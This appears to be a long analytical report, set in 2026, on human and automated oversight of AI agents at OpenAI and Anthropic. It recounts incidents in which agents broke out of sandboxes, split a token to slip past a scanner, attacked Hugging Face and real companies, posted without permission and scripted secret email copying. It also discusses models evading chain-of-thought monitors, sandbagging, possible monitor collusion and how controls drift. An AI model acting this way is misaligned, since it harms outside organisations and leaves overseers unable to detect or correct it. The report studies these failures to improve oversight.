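The third recommendation may be the hardest to follow, because it means testing employees. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review monitors' flags. They quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarisation and human review steps, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Other industries do test their reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and American clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results only the tester knows. People, like AI models, behave differently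 when they suspect they are being tested, so scores on such tests probably overstate how well reviewers normally do.

On the fourth recommendation, Pistillo and colleagues go further than GovAI and would measure the time until someone has fixed the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week. Delays could also grow quickly in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to get through them. They would surely work faster, but nobody has shown how much faster without becoming careless.

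Outsiders could check some of these figures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside a company examine its monitoring coverage, flagging, escalation and human review.

### Whether the reasoning stays readable

A good test result may not hold for later models, because the conditions that monitoring depends on can change. For example, a monitor often can't tell why an agent took an action unless the agent writes down its reasoning, and later models might not do so.

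In early 2026 the evidence on monitoring was fairly encouraging. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These models needed written reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR thought monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Monitoring systems already in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality. OpenAI found in March that reasoning models at the time struggled to control what they wrote in their chain of thought.

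However, training can make the reasoning less revealing. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to some of its graders, which are models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. If a grader gives lower scores when the reasoning mentions something bad, the model being trained may learn to stop mentioning it. OpenAI found the mistake, which resembled Anthropic's, after building a system to detect this kind of grading and using it to check past training runs.

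OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. It found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on graders' scores, and that monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. It repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no change in this ability. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model it was using as its main monitor.

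Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT means chain of thought, RL reinforcement learning) mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. His remaining concern is about effects too rare for OpenAI's measurements to detect.

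The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. The review describes a hypothetical case in which the model's reasoning mentioned a wish to gain power in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader marked it down. That would be only 15 attempts in every million, so the average scores would hardly change. But frontier training involves so many attempts that the model could still learn to leave such wishes out, while its reasoning on other subjects stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at around 3%. Even then, he expects the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The developer would mainly have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals.

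OpenAI may know more than it has published, and it added several important details after Redwood asked for them. The review still says the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively. It also warns against focusing too narrowly on accidents of this kind. Training a model on its final answers can change its reasoning too, and a model that learns from an earlier model's outputs may inherit that model's habits. Either effect could matter more than the accidental grading did.

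In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. In the model's official documentation, quoted by The Stack, OpenAI calls this a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

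OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary text, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. An agent without bad intentions is safer than one with them, even if only the first can hide what it intends. But developers rely partly on an agent's reasoning to find out whether its intentions are bad.

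This also makes the simulation with 54,000 tasks harder to interpret. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's. Astra would then get half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. The real difference in detection is probably smaller, because the monitor also has access to the agent's actions, and OpenAI's results under pressure may not generalise to ordinary coding tasks. But some of the apparent improvement could come from the monitor catching less of the new model's misbehaviour. Tests that check directly whether the model broke a rule would be better evidence, since they don't depend on the monitor noticing.

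Future models may not need to write down as much of their reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring. A company that alone keeps its models' reasoning readable may fall behind its competitors, so a shared standard makes more sense than a unilateral promise.

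### When the monitor shares the agent's faults

Monitoring also works only if the monitor can recognise what the agent did wrong and will report it. Critics objected for this reason when OpenAI used its newest model to monitor its coding agents. The company monitors its agents because it doesn't fully trust them, so it seems odd to use a monitor that might conceal misbehaviour by its own copies.

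An OpenAI employee who worked on the system agreed that the company needs to watch for and measure collusion. But he thought it made sense, on balance, to rely mainly on the most powerful models, alongside the older ones that also read every session. One reason was that the misbehaviour OpenAI had seen came mostly from agents too intent on finishing a task, or on seeming to finish it.

This is a reasonable answer for the problems OpenAI has found. An agent that borrows a password does so to finish its task, and a copy whose task is to look for broken rules doesn't share that motive. The answer is weaker if a model is loyal to its own copies, because a monitor that is very good at recognising misconduct could then choose not to report it.

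Honest monitors can also share blind spots. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad sessions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad sessions will get past both. But if half of each monitor's misses are cases neither can recognise, perhaps because both learned from the same data that the behaviour was normal, adding the second monitor reduces the misses only from 10% to a little over 5%. Adding ten more with the same blind spot would not get them below 5%.

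Older models are therefore useful only to the extent that they make different mistakes from newer ones. They may not always do this, because the same company built them and newer models may have been trained partly on their outputs. OpenAI could publish how often its monitors miss the same constructed transcripts, and outsiders would learn much more from that than from the number of monitors it uses.

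### How working controls can weaken

A company can run into trouble even when every stage works as designed, because of how the stages fit together. Carlucci and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI, looked for such problems in their reconstruction of a generic frontier developer. They used three methods designed for complex systems in which safety depends on how the parts interact. They did not estimate probabilities because there is no record of catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate them.

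The first method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, treats a company's published safety documents as a design and looks for missing parts. It produced about 50 findings, including the duties with no named owner. The documents describe access controls, lists of approved commands, sandboxes and automatic tests, but not who writes the rules that these enforce. Reviewers examine each code change, but the documents name nobody responsible for checking the combined effect of a year of small exceptions to the rules.

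The second, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, maps who controls what and identifies how each action could become unsafe. For example, a shutdown order could come too late because a warning was held up in a queue, or because staff understood the warning at once but took too long to get a decision.

The third is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which asks how ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause harm. It led to four patterns:

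- Controls drift in the same direction. Staff grant exceptions, leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of code grows, and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each choice may be sensible, but together they weaken several safeguards at once.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitors and safeguards remain calibrated to its predecessor.
- Agents' code, tests and documentation gradually fill the codebase, and people and monitors come to treat them as normal. If the agents consistently make the same mistake, the tests may come to contain it too.
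- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and tend to check whether the code matches the explanation when they should be judging the code independently. This can happen even to careful reviewers who have plenty of time.

The first two patterns affect how to interpret a monitor's results. A rule that has never caught anything may be useless, or it may target rare behaviour that hasn't happened yet. Before removing it, staff could test it on constructed examples of that behaviour. They would also need to repeat their tests whenever the agent's model changed, since a detection rate measured on Sol's sessions might not hold for Astra's.

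Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any developer has these potential hazards. They worked from documents that describe how people are supposed to work, and they acknowledge that other analysts might have found different hazards in the same material. They used language models to suggest some of the patterns and scenarios. The third method assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against the controls. The analysis also relied on descriptions of monitoring done after a session had ended, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since added faster checks.

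A one-off audit would be unlikely to detect gradual drift. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want developers to regularly report figures such as how much activity they monitor, how long they take to intervene after an alert, and how many exceptions to their permissions are in force and for how long. Because some of these details could expose weaknesses in a company's security, they suggest publishing aggregated or redacted figures and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

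## What did the failures of 2026 show about oversight?

In 2026, without being told to, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, posted on public websites without permission and took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Most of this happened in training runs and evaluations, but both companies had concentrated their monitoring on agents that write code. The cases went wrong in different ways, and a human approval step would have helped with some much more than others.

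### Steps that looked acceptable one at a time

OpenAI's long-running model, which lost and later regained its internal access, had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had tested it with evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods. Staff had some reason to trust the sandbox, because earlier models that hit a restriction had stopped and returned to the user.

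In one test, this model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. OpenAI reports that it kept trying until it found a weakness in the sandbox, which took an hour, and then published the results. Six later record-setting entries to the benchmark cited the post, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

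Someone asked to approve a public post would presumably have refused. But the same model also split an access token in two to get it past a scanner, and a person reviewing those commands one at a time might well have approved them all. An approval step is also useful only if the agent can't bypass it. This model had already escaped the sandbox meant to stop it from publishing, so an approval step would have needed stronger enforcement than the sandbox had.

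OpenAI noticed these problems while its staff were using the model, but doesn't say when. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with a monitor that followed the whole session. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. That rating seems too low for one of the missed actions, a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, since it did no damage only because it timed out.

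### Activity that the monitors did not cover

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities and relied on isolation to keep the test safe. Agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' chain of thought, but it acknowledged in its August technical report that it had focused them on internal coding rather than research work like this.

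The agents had to exploit flaws in software. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant for downloading software. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those they discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for solutions to their tasks broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and some private data. METR (2026) investigated the attack with Redwood Research and counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

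The attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the answer the test required. They kept going because they had read about a stricter version of the scoring that OpenAI wasn't using.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems, where agents gained administrator control of a cluster that day. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, nine days after the first break-in.

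### The warnings before the attack

It would be wrong to conclude that nobody at OpenAI saw anything until then. People had come across parts of the problem three times:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, a decision also reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
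- **5 July.** After the software service crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it.

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the 5 July incident had not realised that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen it more than five weeks earlier.

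This evaluation had human approval, at least in effect. People could have stopped the run on 27 June and chose not to, and they allowed the work to resume on 7 July. Another approval step would have helped only if the person responsible had known what the other teams knew, or had been expected to stop the work when in doubt.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour after studying the incident, so it was partly testing them on a case it already knew. The page might also have failed to prevent the break-in, as the 27 June alert did two weeks beforehand. OpenAI now expects staff to pause unless they can show that a serious alert is false, and this new rule might have made more difference than the better monitor.

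Outsiders have not been able to check much of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period starts after all three warnings and ends before the alert that led OpenAI to act, so it leaves out most of the decisions that people made. Redwood notes that confirming OpenAI's report was out of scope, and that OpenAI had redacted important information. Almost everything known about people's part in the failure comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing how its staff responded.

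OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack by 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI said on 18 August that its largest planned run was still on hold and that many other jobs would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems.

### Isolation that nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review roughly 141,000 of its own transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. It later added a fourth (Anthropic, 2026).

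In all four, Anthropic believed that the test environment had no internet connection, and the prompts contained the same claim. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude's assignment was to break into a fictional target, and it ended up attacking real ones:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
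- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used a simple scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found no other cases as serious.

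The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July came from six runs out of roughly 141,000. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

Approving Claude's actions one by one might not have worked either. An approver who thought the environment was sealed would have seen Claude attacking what looked like a simulated company, which was its assignment. But requiring someone to confirm that the environment was sealed before the first run could have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Checking the environment also takes much less human attention than approving each action, since one check can cover thousands of runs.

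Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation and confirm that each task can be solved before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to explicitly forbid internet access. If a prompt falsely says there is no connection, the model has a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise, but an instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has left the connection open.

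Giving the agent a person to ask might also have helped. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. The Opus 4.6 run might have ended harmlessly if the model had been able to hand the task back. Mythos 5, however, continued when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

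Checking that a test environment is isolated doesn't help when evaluators deliberately give agents internet access. In one of the outside tests that OpenAI has described, the UK's AI Security Institute did this to make conditions closer to those a real attacker would have. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Such tests need clear limits on what the agent may attack, and a person or system able to stop it during the run.

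### Tests that gave no warning

Anthropic's pre-release audits of model behaviour had found milder forms of the same problems, such as a model rationalising conduct it had previously called unethical, but gave no warning of anything this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed evidence about whether the environment was real.

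Once Anthropic built such a test, the behaviour was easy to reproduce. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, which is better but still high. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply outside a simulation, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

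The original incidents had occurred in evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, so some of the evidence that the audits missed was in the company's own test transcripts. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of these, however, using automated tools.

The people who did read the transcripts could also be misled. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in its chain of thought. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on Claude's account of its beliefs. When Anthropic tested one of its new offline monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor also accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated, and it missed the attack.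 The new monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

A human approver could be misled in the same way. She would do better to look at what the agent was about to do, and where, before reading its explanation.

Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed to the incidents, though it has not found a single cause. During the April freeze, staff had flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. One reason for the freeze was the accidental use of the model's chain of thought in some training runs. Anthropic traced this to several misconfigurations and, while searching for them, found other problems in code that had become messy over time. Human approval was not a reliable safeguard here either, since the people reviewing flagged environments sometimes dismissed correct flags.

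In the spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. But Anthropic acknowledges that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run in outside partners' environments.

### OpenAI's September pause

In September another configuration error, this time at OpenAI, gave a research model limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models.

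*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came on 25 September, within hours of a separate disclosure about the summer. Agents assigned to gather information from federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. Some found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The harm was small, but the agents were doing ordinary information-gathering, so incidents of this kind were not confined to tests in which agents were supposed to attack something.

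OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using flaws that were previously unknown. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, blocked internet access, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut runs down. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. (That puts the start at 20 September, five days before the public announcement.)

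The decision to restart was better supported than the one in July, when evaluations resumed two days after responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. But the evidence for restarting came from OpenAI. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

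On 22 October, METR and Redwood disclosed findings from a pilot review earlier in the year, including a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. The public learned on 23 October that training had been running again for three weeks.

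### Cases that came to light later

Outsiders uncovered one of the summer's cases. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

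The first reports under those rules covered six more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company in November, alleging at least 80 cases in which agents acted out of bounds, according to *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* on the Czech news page volny.centrum.cz (2026). OpenAI disputes the state's account.

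Most of these disclosures concern earlier events, so they don't show that incidents became more common after October. They may show that OpenAI was searching its records more thoroughly. But new cases did occur, and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports one that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them or sent anything. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that training models to resist malicious instructions caused this. Requiring a person's approval before an agent can change how email is forwarded would suit a case like this, because such changes are rare, easy to recognise and potentially harmful.

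An experiment at the research company Trajectory Labs repeated one of the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), on the Russian technology site andreyex.ru, relays a BleepingComputer report of the incident. On 20 October, about 40 agents with an impossible task and orders never to give up began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which noticed the activity. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution, found the real server and went back to it. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

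### Did monitoring and limited use work?

OpenAI draws a more favourable lesson from its long-running model. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should start with limited use, watch closely and be ready to pause. Staff saw the model misbehave, withdrew it, built new tests from the failures and restored access only after the safeguards had improved. They learned things that more testing beforehand would probably not have revealed.

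The public record may also make oversight look worse than it is, because it is rarely reported when a monitor stops an agent at its first bad step. Many of the worst incidents happened in evaluations with the usual safeguards turned off. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the software and instructions OpenAI uses for its public coding agent. Anthropic likewise found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July.

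It is still striking how rarely a live monitor was what alerted people. Where the developers have given enough detail to tell, the cases look like this:

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI, during limited use | Not stated |
| Message board before the Hugging Face attack | An OpenAI team, whose finding did not reach the incident leaders | About two weeks after the first message |
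| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face, then OpenAI through an alert about something else | OpenAI made the connection after nine days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 attack | Anthropic, while collecting old transcripts | About seven months |
| Posts on the German wiki | Outside researchers made it public | Not stated |
| Probing of Epoch AI's website | Epoch AI | Not stated |

Limiting access to a model worked best when its few users could see what it did. The Hugging Face agents also ran on a model that only a small number of OpenAI staff could use, but there were many agents and nobody followed their individual sessions. Limiting who can start a model does little if one person can start hundreds of agents.

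Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, points to the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure as evidence that developers are already losing control. OpenAI could fairly reply that people regained control, but even finding everything that needed to be shut down took time. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

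## Who outside the company can require or check oversight?

Developers designed nearly all the checks described so far, and they could weaken most of them without outside approval. Outsiders can hold a company to its published promises and enforce the few laws that cover internal use of models. They can also examine the company from inside, but only with its permission.

### What developers promise about internal use

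Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every public model, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

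Anthropic may therefore have to publish a report on a model it never releases, which is better than a rule that applies only at launch. But Anthropic promises less than it used to. It once committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it hopes to follow those recommendations but can't promise to. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Its own plans include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

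Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review. Anthropic gave it that power in April.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate. METR's central estimate for October was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is right around this threshold. The estimate had a wide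 range and covered only well-specified tasks, so Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it hadn't crossed the threshold, though that conclusion would also spare it a mandatory review.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to what a model can do. It requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with "High" cybersecurity capabilities, partly because such a model might get around sandboxes or monitoring. For a model that reaches High in AI self-improvement, which is like giving every researcher a skilled engineering assistant, the corresponding rule requires only stronger security. A less developed part of the framework suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for High models that can also act alone for long periods.

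OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. For self-improvement, the Critical level means fully automated research, or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that some Astra training met the company's new security standards. OpenAI itself decided which work was safe enough to continue.

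OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law. It covers released models, but covers internal use only "in some cases" where a model might circumvent oversight. The middle tier of its loss-of-control scale describes a model that can reliably evade monitoring and insert hidden flaws that survive expert review. It would be very useful to know whether a research agent had reached this tier, but OpenAI calls most of the scale exploratory and doesn't assign specific safeguards to each tier.

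### Anthropic's August ratings

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, according to Webull. The company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models.

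The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of risk reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he welcomed Anthropic's because it revealed alarming facts that the company could have kept to itself. He assumed that the company had not silently left out the worst.

Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. For its review of Anthropic's February report, METR received an unpublished supplement that included an internal review and some results from the company's tracking of research speed, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it wrote a second review to match the planned changes, but it still recommended the original review, which assessed the report as first submitted. People who read only the second review might see the corrected argument without learning what the reviewers had objected to.

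### Making the case before training continues

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea to training and says it is working towards full safety cases.

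A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't do serious damage outside the company. To support this, the developer would need evidence that the sandbox would contain the model, that monitors would detect an escape, and that staff would stop the run in time. Reviewers could then challenge each step. For example, the argument that monitoring makes harm from an escape unlikely fails if nobody has to respond to the alerts.

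Developers' public documents often don't name who is accountable for oversight, a problem OpenAI's guidelines try to address. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the managers in charge would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

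The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company said it had also introduced safety cases. These are significant improvements, but OpenAI's own staff and board still judge whether the evidence is good enough, whereas operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs in Britain have to satisfy an outside regulator.

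On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry prove their safeguards before crossing agreed capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. A planned standards body may eventually help. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to form one by early 2027.

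### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also explain how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company.

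The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't set a minimum for how much agent activity a company monitors, how much misbehaviour its monitors catch, or how much code a person reads. A company with poor monitoring could comply if it described its approach accurately and followed it.

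California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but also gives companies a reason to promise less in the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their voluntary safety policies separate from their legal compliance frameworks. There are ordinary reasons for this, such as differing legal definitions of risk, but an ambitious goal in the voluntary policy is probably harder to enforce.

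A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident involve physical harm or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test meant to provoke it. This category is probably the only one that could cover most of the 2026 incidents, since they caused no reported injuries. An agent that splits a token to get it past a scanner has arguably deceived its developer, but it is much less clear that it has made a catastrophe materially more likely. The public can't easily find out how companies interpret this category, because California exempts the reports from its public records law.

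New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 may add duties, but we have not confirmed its final terms, so we leave it out of the comparison below.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor, override and stop them. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not software engineering or AI research. So the requirement would not usually apply to a developer's research agents, unless the company used them for a high-risk purpose such as evaluating its employees.

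The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and to report serious incidents. These duties apply to models on the EU market, so they arguably cover a commercial model that its developer also uses for research. The case for covering an unreleased model is weaker, because the Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's preamble also exempts purely internal uses that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. An agent building the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product, but this is unsettled.

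The US federal government puts little pressure on companies. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's earlier reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught its test incidents. Such a letter can embarrass a company but can't compel it to answer. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal more, since a court can order a company to hand over records.

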